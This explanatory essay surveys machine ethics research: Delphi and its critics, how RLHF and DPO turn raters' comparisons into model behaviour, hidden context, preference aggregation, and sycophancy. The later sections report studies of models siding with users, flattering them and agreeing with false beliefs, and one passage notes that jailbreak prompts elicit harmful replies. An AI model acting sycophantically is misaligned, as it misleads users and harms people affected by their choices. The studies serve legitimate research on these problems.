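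Some of the labels aren't moral verdicts. Talat and colleagues found that Delphi labelled drinking soy milk with a soy allergy "bad", and gave "you shouldn't" for drinking coffee, both for Mormons and for pregnant women. The soy milk and pregnancy answers are health advice, and the answer about Mormons is a religious rule. Jiang and colleagues included a broad range of social norms because some moral psychologists argue that no coherent line separates moral norms from merely conventional ones. This is a fair defence of including rudeness, but not allergies. Someone who drinks soy milk despite an allergy is unwise, but it would be odd to blame her for it.

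The score also depends on who did the judging. In their first account of Delphi, Jiang and colleagues called their data diverse. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021) replied in *A Word on Machine Ethics* that this could refer to the annotators' backgrounds, their moral views or the range of examples, and that the evidence supported neither of the first two. Most of the annotators were white Americans. Nobody had asked them about their moral attitudes, and people from varied backgrounds may still hold similar opinions. By 2025 Jiang and colleagues acknowledged that the data came from a limited part of the population. They had recruited both the annotators and the crowdworkers who evaluated Delphi's answers through the online marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk, and had collected no demographic details about the evaluators. If both groups overlooked the same moral considerations, the resulting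 errors would not have lowered the score.

### Keeping the disagreement

Scruples shows one way to avoid rewarding only the majority's view. For each anecdote, it records how many readers gave each verdict, so a story that divided readers 60 to 40 looks different from one on which they all agreed. Researchers can then check the probabilities a model gives, using the same kind of loss as in training. For the 60–40 case, the average loss (with natural logarithms) is

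−0.6 log p − 0.4 log(1 − p),

where p is again the model's probability for the majority's verdict. A model that gives p = 0.6 has a loss of 0.67. A model that is almost certain of the majority's verdict, with p = 0.99, has a loss of 1.85, nearly three times as much. On this measure, the model does best by being as divided as the readers are.

"About 40% of readers would side with you" tells someone more about how people would react to what she did than "it's rude" does. It is less useful if she wants to know whether she was in the wrong, because the counts, like single verdicts, leave out people's reasons. The 40% may have a different view of bikes and flatmates, or they may have noticed a detail in the story that the others missed.

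### Mistakes that few people would make

Delphi sometimes made mistakes that hardly any person would make. Jiang and colleagues give the example of "performing genocide if it creates jobs". People see at once that no number of jobs could justify genocide, but Delphi was unreliable on queries like this. Such trade-offs are rare in the Norm Bank, as you would expect from a collection about everyday life. A plausible explanation is that creating jobs usually makes an action look better, and Delphi had been trained on too few examples of actions that no benefit could excuse. A model that learns from examples can fail on unusual questions even when the answers are obvious to people. Jiang and colleagues also built a hybrid version with explicit rules, partly to catch errors of this sort.

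Other mistakes came from the annotators' culture. Delphi had learned some differences between countries, since it labelled greeting someone with a kiss on the cheek "normal" in France and "rude" in Vietnam. But it also labelled eating with your left hand "normal" in India and Sri Lanka, where people consider it unclean and offensive. Delphi applied the American norm even though the query named the country.

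To measure bias against social groups, Jiang and colleagues combined 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 identities, which gave 8,094 statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". They assumed that everyone should have every right, so they counted any output from Delphi that disagreed with a statement as bias. This happened in 1.3% of cases. The error rate was about 6% for groups defined by wealth or class, especially poor and homeless people, and was also relatively high for people from places such as North Korea and the Middle East. There were no errors for groups defined by gender or sexual orientation. Delphi also made errors about wealthy, non-disabled and beautiful people, though less often. Jiang and colleagues suggest this is because people rarely mention such advantages except to criticise them.

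Some of these errors may not be prejudice. "People from North Korea have the right to…" can be a claim about what the law there allows, in which case disagreement may be accurate. Jiang and colleagues therefore tried the same statements with "should have the right", and the error rate fell from 1.3% to 0.2%. Much of the apparent bias may have come from interpreting the statements as descriptions of an unjust world. But some disagreement remained with the statements about homeless people and North Koreans, and this is harder to excuse.

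Jiang and colleagues tried to correct these faults by training a new model, Delphi+, on more data. They selected 78,131 queries that members of the public had typed into Delphi's online demonstration. About 13,000 concerned gender, 16,000 race, and 30,000 other identities such as religion or nationality. At least three annotators reviewed Delphi's answer to each query and corrected it if they thought it was wrong. The researchers then trained Delphi+ on the Norm Bank plus the resulting 200,000 items. Errors on the rights statements fell from 1.3% to 0.7%, and on the "should" versions from 0.2% to 0.1%.

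Targeted examples removed nearly half of the measured errors. Crowdworkers still supplied the verdicts, but researchers chose which subjects needed more of them, and they based that choice on a view about justice that they hadn't learned from the crowd. The method also works only if annotators recognise the errors. A prejudice that most annotators shared would remain, and might even become stronger.

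### Does Delphi describe or prescribe?

Talat and colleagues would object to Delphi even if it made none of these mistakes. They argue that a model that generates moral judgements is unsafe however accurate it is, because the approach rests on a misunderstanding of what moral judgements are.

Talat and colleagues compare learning moral verdicts from labelled examples with a contest in which people guessed the weight of an ox, and the average guess was very close to the truth. Averaging works well there because the ox has a definite weight, which anyone can check on a scale. They call it a category error to treat morality as the same sort of question. The average view also often just reflects the status quo. They point out that most people in parts of Europe hold hostile views of Roma, and a model fitted to verdicts from those places could reproduce that hostility.

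The philosopher John Rawls proposed looking for common patterns in many people's judgements. In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) argue that a method like his is useful whether or not there are moral truths. A refined version of common sense may get closer to those truths if they exist, and the method still gives a coherent picture of what people believe if they don't. This is a reasonable answer to the point about the ox, but it doesn't help with the hostility to Roma, because averaging people's judgements doesn't remove a prejudice that most of them share. This is why Jiang and colleagues also want top-down constraints.

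The main dispute is whether Delphi describes people's morality or prescribes what they should do. According to Talat and colleagues, a moral judgement says how things ought to be, so a system that outputs one is prescribing, whatever its builders intended. They also point out that the builders called the Norm Bank a moral textbook for machines, which a purely descriptive model wouldn't need. Jiang and colleagues reply that their goal is strictly descriptive. Some philosophers have tried to derive what people ought to do from shared judgements, but this would take further arguments, which Jiang and colleagues don't claim to provide. Their website warned people not to use the outputs as advice, and in 2025 they wrote that Delphi certainly wasn't ready to be an authoritative guide to daily decisions.

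Talat and colleagues go too far when they say that giving a moral judgement is prescriptive in every context. An anthropologist who writes "it's rude to eat with your left hand" in her notes is recording a custom, and a researcher can likewise read Delphi's "it's rude" as short for "American crowdworkers would call this rude". But a member of the public who asks about her own life and is told "it's wrong" is unlikely to read the answer that way. The Delphi demonstration received more than four million queries, and it could easily have begun every answer with "Most of our annotators would say".

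Some uses of Delphi are also hard to call descriptive. Jiang and colleagues used it to choose between candidate sentences from a story-writing program so that the stories would be kinder. Human evaluators rated the results between 12.1% and 30.5% higher for their social and moral qualities than the strongest alternatives, and the language was no worse. Other researchers have used Delphi to steer a program away from harmful actions in text-based games. These may be good uses, but the crowd's typical verdict now determines what another system does, so it serves as a standard as well as a finding.

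Talat and colleagues add that variety in the data becomes a problem once a model prescribes what people should do. A description of a divided public can include opposing views, but a single set of norms that included them would contradict itself. Delphi avoids the contradiction by giving one verdict per query, which leaves out the views of people who disagreed. A model trained to report disagreement, as Scruples would allow, could include those views, but the user would still have to work out which side is right.

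Talat and colleagues' remaining objection is about accountability. If your flatmate calls you rude, you can ask her why, and she may defend what she said or take it back. Delphi's verdict on a new situation draws on the judgements of many crowdworkers, but none of them gave that verdict, knows about it or can answer for it. Talat and colleagues think this matters because moral views improve when people challenge accepted norms, as they did with slavery. In their phrase, a model that issues verdicts people cannot dispute offers "populism without democracy". If a company built such a model into a larger system, the people affected might not find out that a moral prediction had played a part, although European data protection law gives them some rights to challenge automated decisions.

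Talat and colleagues would prefer developers to make AI safe in the way that seat belts make cars safe, without requiring the device to understand ethics. This would work for many systems, but it helps less with a chatbot, because people will ask it about their bosses and flatmates whatever its developers intended. Declining to answer also affects the person who wanted help, and the developers are responsible for choosing that response. They are equally responsible for the verdicts of a model like Delphi if they release one as an adviser, even though the crowd supplied the labels.

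## How preference optimisation turns comparisons into behaviour

Delphi's outputs were only a few words long, so its builders could collect a verdict for every training item. People who ask a chatbot about their own lives usually want a paragraph or two, and no single reply is the right one to copy. It is much easier to ask somebody which of two replies is better. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives this as a reason developers turned to comparisons.

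Suppose someone writes, "My sister asked me to look after her children on Saturday and I said no, for the third time. Was that wrong?" A comforting reply might be "You're allowed to rest, and you don't owe anyone your weekend." A candid one might be "You can say no, but she nursed you through flu, and a third refusal probably hurt. Ring her." Suppose 70% of raters prefer the comforting reply.

The standard way to use such choices is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on good example replies. The fine-tuned model then produces pairs of replies, raters choose between them, and the developers fit a reward model to the choices. Finally, they train the language model to produce replies that the reward model scores highly.

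### From choices to scores

To fit a reward model, developers need a rule that connects scores to choices. A popular one is the Bradley–Terry model. If r(y) is the score of reply y, then

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp(r(y₁)) / [exp(r(y₁)) + exp(r(y₂))].

Two replies with equal scores should each win half the time. Rearranging the formula gives the gap in scores that corresponds to any split among the raters:

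r(y₁) − r(y₂) = ln[P / (1 − P)].

For a 70/30 split, the gap is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85.

Developers don't work this out pair by pair. The reward model is often a copy of the starting language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number. Training adjusts its parameters to make this quantity as small as possible:

loss = −Σ log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

Here x is the question, and σ(d) = 1/(1 + exp(−d)) turns a difference in scores, d, into a probability. The loss is the same kind used to train Delphi, so for a single pair it is lowest when the predicted split matches the raters' split.

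The gap reflects how many raters agreed, which can differ greatly from how much they cared. If 99% of raters prefer a reply without a spelling mistake to the same reply with one, the gap is ln 99, or about 4.6. That is more than five times the gap between comfort and candour, though few people would think the spelling mattered more.

The scores are also only relative, like the comparisons behind them. Rafailov and colleagues show that adding the same amount to every score for a given question changes neither the predicted choices nor the resulting language model.

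### How training amplifies a majority

In the last stage, developers train the language model to maximise

average reward − β × KL(new model ‖ starting model).

The second term is a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the new model's probabilities are from the old ones, and β sets how much that counts. Without the penalty, the best strategy would be to give the highest-scoring reply every time. The penalty preserves some variety and keeps the model close to the kind of text on which the reward model's scores are accurate.

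This problem has an exact solution:

new(y | x) = start(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. When we compare two replies to the same question, it cancels out:

new odds = starting odds × exp(reward gap / β)

The table applies this to the question about the sister, for a starting model that is equally likely to give either reply.

| Penalty weight β | Odds of comforting over candid | Share of comforting replies |
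|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 to 3 | 70% |
| 0.5 | 5.4 to 1 | 84.5% |
| 0.2 | 69 to 1 | 98.6% |
| 0.1 | About 4,780 to 1 | 99.98% |

The raters' opinions are the same in every row. With a weight of 1, the model reproduces the split among the raters. With a weight of 0.1, users would almost never see the candid reply, although three in ten raters preferred it.

The result also depends on the starting odds. If the starting model is nine times as likely to be candid as comforting, then with a weight of 1 the trained model comforts people only about one time in five. A weight of 0.1 still gives odds of more than 500 to 1 in favour of comfort. Real training only approximates these optimal values, but it shifts behaviour in the same direction.

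Amplification is often what developers want. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half the population believes. A good model should know about the misconception, but it shouldn't repeat it in half of its answers. If most raters can recognise the better reply, amplifying their preference makes the model more reliable than a typical rater. If most of them are wrong, it makes the model more reliably wrong. (The 70% here is invented, and how often people really prefer the soothing answer is an empirical question.)

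Direct preference optimisation (DPO) gets to the same solution without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the exact solution to express the reward in terms of the two language models:

r(x, y) = β log[new(y | x) / start(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

Z(x) is a sum over every possible reply, so it is very expensive to estimate. But the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same question, and Z(x) cancels again. Substituting the rest into the reward model's loss gives

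loss = −Σ log σ(β log[new(chosen)/start(chosen)] − β log[new(rejected)/start(rejected)]).

Training on this loss makes chosen replies more probable and rejected ones less so, with the biggest adjustments for pairs the model currently ranks in the wrong order. For the question about the sister, the optimum is the same as in the table.

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models with up to 6 billion parameters. DPO controlled the sentiment of generated text better than the usual form of RLHF, and matched or improved on it in summarisation and single-turn dialogue. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) credits DPO with making training simpler and more stable. These advantages help engineers, but DPO learns from the same comparisons as RLHF and inherits any problems with them.

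### Raters who picture different situations

The Bradley–Terry model gives each reply one true score and treats disagreement as random variation around it. But raters often have reasons for disagreeing. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the training data. This includes the rater's values, income and understanding of the instructions, and even the day of the week if it affects her answers.

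They proved that, when there is hidden context, ordinary preference learning ranks options by a voting rule known as the Borda count. An option's Borda count is the average probability that it beats the other options:

BC(a) = (1/n) Σ P(a preferred to b),

where the sum runs over all n options b. The proof assumes unlimited data in which raters compare every pair equally often.

Suppose raters rank three replies to "Is it all right to ignore my boss's phone call?" Reply A is "Yes, let it ring." Reply B is "Text him to ask if it's urgent." Reply C gives the same advice as B but adds a lecture on professionalism. Sixty percent of raters rank them A, B, C, and the other forty percent rank them B, C, A.

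| Reply | Beats A | Beats B | Beats C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: let it ring | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B: text him | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C: text him, with a lecture | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

(The table leaves out each reply's comparison with itself, which doesn't affect the order.)

When fitted to these percentages, the Bradley–Terry model ranks B first, although most people prefer A to B. B's score is about 0.3 higher than A's, which corresponds to 58% of raters preferring B, but the true figure is 40%. With equal starting odds and a penalty weight of 0.1, the trained model would give reply B about 21 times as often as reply A.

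Without C, A would win by 60 to 40. Everyone thinks C is worse than B, so B wins every comparison with C, which raises B's average. The result therefore depends partly on which bad replies are in the pool. The starting model usually generates the pool, and it may well produce several versions of the same advice.

B is an acceptable winner because nobody ranks it last, and asking whether the call is urgent is arguably better advice than ignoring it. But B won because the options included a tedious lecture, and adding an equally tedious version of A would have helped A.

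The Borda count can also reward people for misreporting their preferences. If the 60% pretended to prefer the lecture to B, the averages would be 60% for A, 50% for C and 40% for B, and A would win. A rater paid by the task has little reason to do this, but a company that learns from its users' feedback could be vulnerable to an organised group.

Raters who agree completely about morality can still choose different answers. Suppose every rater thinks that you may ignore a call that can wait, but not a call when you're on emergency duty. The question doesn't say whether the call can wait or whether you're on duty, so the raters fill in the circumstances. 80% picture an office worker at home in the evening, and the other 20%, perhaps nurses and engineers, picture somebody on call. They then compare "Yes, let it ring" with "No, pick up".

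Raters prefer the first reply by 80 to 20, so the reward gap is ln 4, or about 1.39. If both replies start out equally likely and the penalty weight is 0.1, the trained model is about a million times more likely to give the first reply than the second. No rater made a moral mistake, but the model will tell almost everyone who asks this question without context to let it ring, including a hospital technician who forgot to mention that he is on the emergency rota.

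The votes also don't record how much harm each mistake would do. Suppose picking up needlessly causes 1 unit of harm, in annoyance, and missing an emergency causes 20. Averaged over the situations the raters pictured, letting it ring causes 0.2 × 20 = 4 units of harm, and picking up causes 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. Picking up is therefore a much better policy, even though four out of five raters vote against it.

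Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a similar case in which a company trains a college-admissions assistant on customer feedback. Most customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. The assistant learns to mention the grant less, which slightly helps the majority but badly harms the students who need to know about it.

More data would not solve this, because Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the average benefit of each option from comparisons alone, even from an unlimited number of them. They also identified conditions under which ordinary preference learning ranks the options correctly, roughly when the hidden influences vary the value of every option in the same way. That reasonably describes careless clicking, but not raters who have different jobs and picture different phone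 calls.

A reply that states a condition, such as "Yes, if it can wait, but not if you're on call", would partly solve this problem because it is good advice in both imagined situations. If the starting model produces such replies and raters choose them, preference optimisation will teach the model to mention the condition. But a rater who pictured an evening at home may find the condition unnecessary and prefer the shorter reply.

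### Do people have stable preferences to collect?

These calculations assume that each rater has a fixed ranking. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) tested whether people's moral preferences are that stable by asking the same people the same questions repeatedly. Their two studies had 30 and 82 participants, who took part in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In each session, participants saw pairs of fictional patients who needed a kidney and chose which patient should get the only one available. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, with the layout shuffled to make them harder to recognise.

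In the second study, people chose their usual patient at least 99% of the time for the three pairs on which nearly everyone agreed, and between 86% and 88% of the time for the three controversial pairs. One controversial pair was a choice between a patient who would gain 10 years of life and had an elderly dependent, and a patient who would gain 20 years and had no dependents. Across both studies, people departed from their usual answer to controversial questions about 10–18% of the time.

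Slips of the finger probably don't explain this, because the second study asked people to confirm each choice, and they changed it in fewer than 2% of cases. They made changes more often when they found a decision difficult.

These people's choices were far from random, even on the controversial pairs. The Bradley–Terry model also allows for some inconsistency. But a survey that asks each question once can't distinguish a person who is torn from one who is sure. In pooled data, a hundred people who each waver between two replies can look the same as two groups that firmly disagree.

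The instability also matters for active learning, in which a program uses a person's earlier answers to choose the most informative next comparison, so that fewer questions are needed. In *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) point out that this technique assumes that people have stable preferences, that their answers contain little noise, and that the researcher has chosen a type of model that can represent how they decide. They simulated people who violated these assumptions and compared two forms of active learning with asking random questions.

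When the simulated people changed their preferences after the first few questions, one form of active learning recovered quickly as long as there were few features to consider. After a drastic change with many features, both forms did no better than asking random questions, and sometimes worse, because they had relied on answers that were now out of date. Active learning also lost its advantage when the simulated people decided in a way that the researcher's model couldn't represent, though it still worked with small amounts of noise. These were simulations, so they show what would go wrong if people behaved this way, but not how many people do.

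Some of the same researchers later asked people to explain their choices. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the American public about who should receive a kidney. Participants first said which facts about a patient should count, then talked through three choices between patients.

Half of the participants used thresholds or similar rules instead of adding up the considerations. One participant cared whether a patient had any dependents but not how many, because losing a parent is an enormous harm whether one child suffers it or two. Others gave weight to children only if they were young. A linear model, which multiplies each fact by a fixed weight and adds up the results, can't represent reasoning like this.

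This is a good objection to linear models, which researchers have often used for moral preferences. It is much weaker against the neural networks that serve as reward models for chatbots, because these can represent thresholds and exceptions. Keswani and colleagues acknowledge that such networks may predict better, but they worry that it is hard to check whether a network handles the morally relevant facts as people do. One participant had the same worry and said of AI systems, "They don't have my thought process."

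Four participants changed their minds during the interview. One had said that the number of hours a patient could work after the transplant shouldn't matter. While comparing two patients, this participant realised that working hours might indicate how good the patients' lives would be, and began to take them into account. This looks more like somebody thinking of a new reason than like noise. A survey that stopped at the first answer would have recorded the less considered view.

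Six participants were unsure of some of their decisions, and some wanted to know more about the patients. Keswani and colleagues suggest that people who fill in missing information differently at different times will give inconsistent answers. Hidden context can therefore vary within one person. A rater may imagine the boss's call as a nuisance on Monday and an emergency on Tuesday without changing her moral views.

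Twenty interviews can't show how common any of this is, especially as the researchers chose two of the three pairs because earlier participants had wavered over them. Kidney allocation is also a hard dilemma, with the facts set out in a list. Everyday questions are often easier, which should make people's answers more stable. But they usually come with fewer facts, so the rater has to imagine more.

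### Combining people's views is a moral choice

Even if raters were perfectly consistent and all pictured the same situation, some would still disagree, and somebody would have to decide how to combine their views. Many researchers see combining views as an attraction of the approach. Nobody has found a moral theory that everyone accepts, so they suggest letting AI systems reflect what people collectively want.

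Baum and Slavkovik reply that this only moves the moral choices elsewhere. Developers still have to decide whose views count, how to measure them and how to combine them. In preference optimisation, they make these decisions when they recruit raters, write the instructions, generate the pool of replies and set the penalty weight β. In the example of the sister, this seemingly technical setting determined whether the minority's view reached three users in ten or almost none.

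They show how much a rule can matter through the example of a moderation system that must decide whether to remove the "Napalm Girl" photograph from a social media post. The picture shows a naked child, which counts against leaving it up, but it is also an important historical document and in the public domain, which both count in favour. If the system permits only options with at least two points in their favour, it may leave the photograph up but may not remove it. If a single point against an option rules it out, the system may do neither, because leaving the photograph up would show a naked child and removing it would suppress a historical document. People could agree on the facts and on which way each fact counts, and still reach different decisions because they combined the facts differently.

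Baum and Slavkovik also distinguish uncertainty about the facts from uncertainty about morality. If raters disagree because they picture different phone calls, it makes sense to find out which kind of call it is. But more information about the call may not settle a disagreement about how much an employee owes her boss. A reward model's single score merges the two kinds of disagreement.

Averaging is a simple way to combine people's views. After the Moral Machine experiment, other researchers proposed describing each participant by a list of weights, one for each feature such as age or number of lives, and averaging the lists to guide self-driving cars. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, examined how this averaging would affect a minority. They imagined a population of two groups, with everyone in a group sharing the same preferences, and treated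 each group's weights as an arrow. The groups disagree more often as the angle between their arrows widens.

By their formulas, a minority of 30% gets its way in less than 30% of the disputed cases, and its share shrinks as the disagreement grows. The minority wins 29.6% of disputes when the two groups' arrows are 30 degrees apart, 25.8% at 90 degrees, and only 12.5% at 150 degrees.

That result assumes that everyone reports their weights honestly. If they don't, the majority can exaggerate its weights to make the average exactly what it wants, whatever the minority reports. Feffer and colleagues show that if the two groups reach a point where neither could gain by changing its report, the majority wins every dispute.

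The alternatives also have drawbacks. Taking the median of each weight removes the incentive to lie, but in this two-group population the majority always wins. Picking one person at random and following her preferences gives the minority its proportionate share on average, but each outcome depends heavily on who is picked. Feffer (2023), in a summary of the work for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, adds that voting can cut short the discussion through which people might reconcile their values. Voting also accepts the options as given, when a real car might be able to sound a warning or use an emergency brake.

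Reward models don't average people's weights in this way, so these percentages don't apply to chatbots. But there is some evidence that fitting a single model to everyone's choices also favours the majority. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) compared several ways of combining preferences from the Moral Machine data, and found that a single model trained on the combined data performed much like approval voting, which picks the option that the most voters approve of.

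### Other ways to handle disagreement

If preference optimisation is already a kind of voting, developers could at least choose the voting rule deliberately. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues argued for this in a 2024 position paper, *Social choice should guide AI alignment in dealing with diverse human feedback*. Social choice theory is the study of how to turn many people's preferences into one decision. According to Baum and Slavkovik, the paper emphasises that a voting rule should give people no reason to misreport their views, and that near-copies of an option shouldn't affect the result. The Borda count fails both tests, as the reply with the lecture showed.

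The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for combining rankings can meet a few modest-sounding requirements at the same time, so developers have to decide which to give up. Baum and Slavkovik also question the requirement of anonymity, that it should make no difference who holds which view. A group choosing a restaurant might reasonably give extra weight to the person whose birthday it is, and people who have lived through something may understand it better than those who haven't.

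*Proportional Aggregation* studies rules that give minorities a fair share over a long series of decisions. This suits a council, where a group that loses one vote can win the next. It is harder to see how it would work for moral advice. A woman who asks about her sister gets one answer, and if that answer is bad, it doesn't help her that someone else's answer followed the minority's view.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, which trains the reward model to give each reply a range of possible scores instead of a single number. When the range is wide, hidden context may be affecting the raters' choices. Developers can then look into the disagreement, or train the language model to avoid replies that score very badly with some raters.

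They tested this on a dataset from the AI company Anthropic. Raters had chosen the more helpful reply in half of the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. The reward model's training data didn't show which question each rater had answered, so that was hidden context. The test used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful reply. An ordinary reward model trained on all the data scored the harmful reply higher for 25.1% of these prompts. A distributional model did so for 13.4% when each reply was judged by a score near the bottom of its range. On harmless prompts, it was slightly worse at identifying the more helpful reply, doing so 66.2% of the time against 68.2% for the ordinary model.

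The improvement came from the caution, since without it the same distributional model scored the harmful reply higher for 32.1% of the prompts, more often than the ordinary model did. The test measured only how reward models rank existing replies, not what a chatbot trained using those models would write.

This caution could help with the phone call. If the raters who pictured an emergency gave "let it ring" a very low score, a cautious model might choose "text him to ask if it's urgent". But a model that avoids whatever some raters strongly dislike also gives prejudiced raters a kind of veto. Some people might hate a reply that treats a quarrel between two husbands like any other marital quarrel. Siththaranjan and colleagues recognise that catering to the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. The range of scores can show that people disagree, but a developer still has to judge whose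 objections deserve weight.

Another option is to fit separate models to different groups or individuals. *Proportional Aggregation* fitted one for each country in the Moral Machine data, and Keswani and colleagues conclude from their interviews that moral models need to be individual. Baum and Slavkovik support this for some purposes, drawing on the economist Amartya Sen's idea that individuals should make certain decisions for themselves. For example, someone who thinks nudity is wrong may want her phone to hide nude pictures, whatever the majority thinks.

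This works best when the decision mainly affects the person who makes it. Moral questions usually involve other people, and a model of the user's preferences might leave out the interests of the sister and the boss. A personal model can also copy a person's blind spots. John didn't notice that the woman standing on the train was uncomfortable, so a model of his preferences would also leave her standing.

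## When people prefer the answer that takes their side

People often find it hardest to judge their own conduct fairly. If you ask whether you treated somebody badly, you would probably rather hear that you didn't, and the other person isn't there to object. So if developers train a chatbot to give answers that users like, you would expect popular answers and sound ones to differ most in personal conflicts. Researchers call the resulting fault sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or side with its user more than the case warrants.

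*Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from the forum r/AmItheAsshole. Someone searched a park for a bin, found none, and left their bags of rubbish hanging on a tree branch. A forum reader told them they were in the wrong, because visitors to a park without bins are expected to take their rubbish home. OpenAI's GPT-4o replied that they weren't in the wrong, and added, "Your intention to clean up after yourselves is commendable." The praise is partly fair, since they did look for a bin. But the reply ignores whoever had to take the bags down, whom the user hadn't mentioned either.

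### How often models side with the user

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in Science, measured how often 11 models did this. They used 3,027 general requests for advice, 2,000 forum posts whose authors the readers had judged to be in the wrong, and 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto some work. A language model labelled the replies, and the researchers calculated

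action endorsement rate = replies that explicitly affirm the action / all replies that take an explicit position on it.

People endorsed the action in 39% of the general requests, and the models' average endorsement rate was 48 percentage points higher. The models also sided with 51% of the posters whom forum readers had judged to be in the wrong, and endorsed 47% of the harmful actions.

The paper summarises this as models affirming users "49% more often than humans". Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* reported that a model is 49 percent more likely than a person to affirm your view. But the figure appears to be in percentage points, because 48, 51 and 47 average about 49. If so, the models' rate on general advice would be about 87%, more than twice the human rate.

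The formula counts only replies that take an explicit position. For the median model, that was 885 of the 3,027 replies to general requests. So models endorsed the user in 87% of the replies that took a position, not 87% of all replies. Leaving out the neutral replies may hide some sycophancy, since Cheng and colleagues found that people often read neutral replies as approval.

*ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark that measures subtler kinds of flattery. On general requests for advice, models validated the user's feelings in 72% of replies, compared with 22% for people. They avoided giving direct guidance in 84%, compared with 21% for people, and accepted the user's framing of the problem in 88%, compared with 60%. Accepting the framing means, for example, helping someone deal with a "difficult" colleague without asking whether the colleague really is difficult.

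### What an agreeable reply does to people

Cheng and colleagues' Science paper also reports three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. The researchers preregistered the experiments, meaning they recorded their plans before collecting the data.

In the first two experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts, all based on posts where forum readers had blamed the author and GPT-4o hadn't. Each participant read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. The first experiment also varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like, and the second varied whether participants thought a person or an AI had written it. In the third, participants recalled a conflict of their own and discussed it over eight turns with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model.

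Participants then rated, on seven-point scales, how much they were in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. The table shows how much the agreeable replies changed the average ratings compared with the critical ones.

| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, varying the tone | 804 | +2.04 (62% higher) | −1.45 (28% lower) |
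| Imagined conflict, varying the supposed author | 801 | +1.53 (43% higher) | −1.03 (21% lower) |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 (25% higher) | −0.49 (10% lower) |

When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received agreement. The replies that agreed with participants were also much less likely to mention the other person's point of view.

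Participants nevertheless preferred the agreeable replies. They rated these replies about 9–15% higher for quality and were 13% more willing to return to the same adviser. They also trusted the model more, by 6–8% for competence and 6–9% for integrity. Many described the sycophantic models as "objective", "fair" or "honest". In the second experiment, agreement had a stronger effect on participants who saw the adviser as more objective.

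Neither the tone of the reply nor its supposed author made a significant difference to how people judged their own behaviour, although they trusted a reply more when they thought a human had written it. So simply telling users they are talking to an AI probably won't protect them.

These experiments show clearly that it matters whether a reply is agreeable or critical. They can't show how much of the difference came from agreement making people surer of themselves and how much from criticism making them less sure, because no group received a neutral reply. The live chats are the most realistic of the three, but their results are the hardest to judge morally. No forum had ruled on those conflicts, and some participants had presumably done nothing wrong, so a reply that made them less willing to apologise may have been good advice. The effect is easier to call harmful in the imagined conflicts,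 where readers had blamed the author.

### From raters' choices to a flattering model

A common explanation for sycophancy is that raters reward agreement, training amplifies the preference, and user feedback makes it worse. Some of these claims have stronger evidence than others.

Raters seem to favour agreement, though perhaps only slightly. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) analysed existing preference data. According to *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026), it found that raters were more likely to choose a reply that matched the user's beliefs, even after allowing for truthfulness and other qualities. For advice, the ELEPHANT study compared the preferred and rejected replies to 1,445 questions. Of the preferred replies, 38% validated the user's feelings, against 33% of the rejected ones. Indirect guidance was also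 slightly more common in the preferred replies (58% against 54%), but acceptance of the user's framing did not differ significantly.

Training can greatly amplify a small preference among raters. Suppose 55% of raters prefer the flattering reply and the starting model is equally likely to give either reply. By the formula in the previous section, a penalty weight of 0.1 makes the trained model give the flattering reply about 88% of the time.

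Shapira and colleagues worked out when this happens. They proved that, in the idealised version of RLHF, training makes agreement with a user's false belief more common exactly when

average of exp(reward/β) over agreeing replies > average of exp(reward/β) over correcting replies,

where β is again the penalty weight and both averages are over the starting model's replies. When training pressure is weak, this amounts to asking which group has the higher average reward. Under strong pressure, the exponential gives much more weight to the highest rewards, so a few very appealing flattering replies can be enough to increase sycophancy even if the typical correction scores better.

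They then tested publicly available reward models on factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing replies had the higher average reward. Next, they had a language model write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of replies grew, sycophancy became more common on the questions where agreeing replies had the higher average reward and less common on the others.

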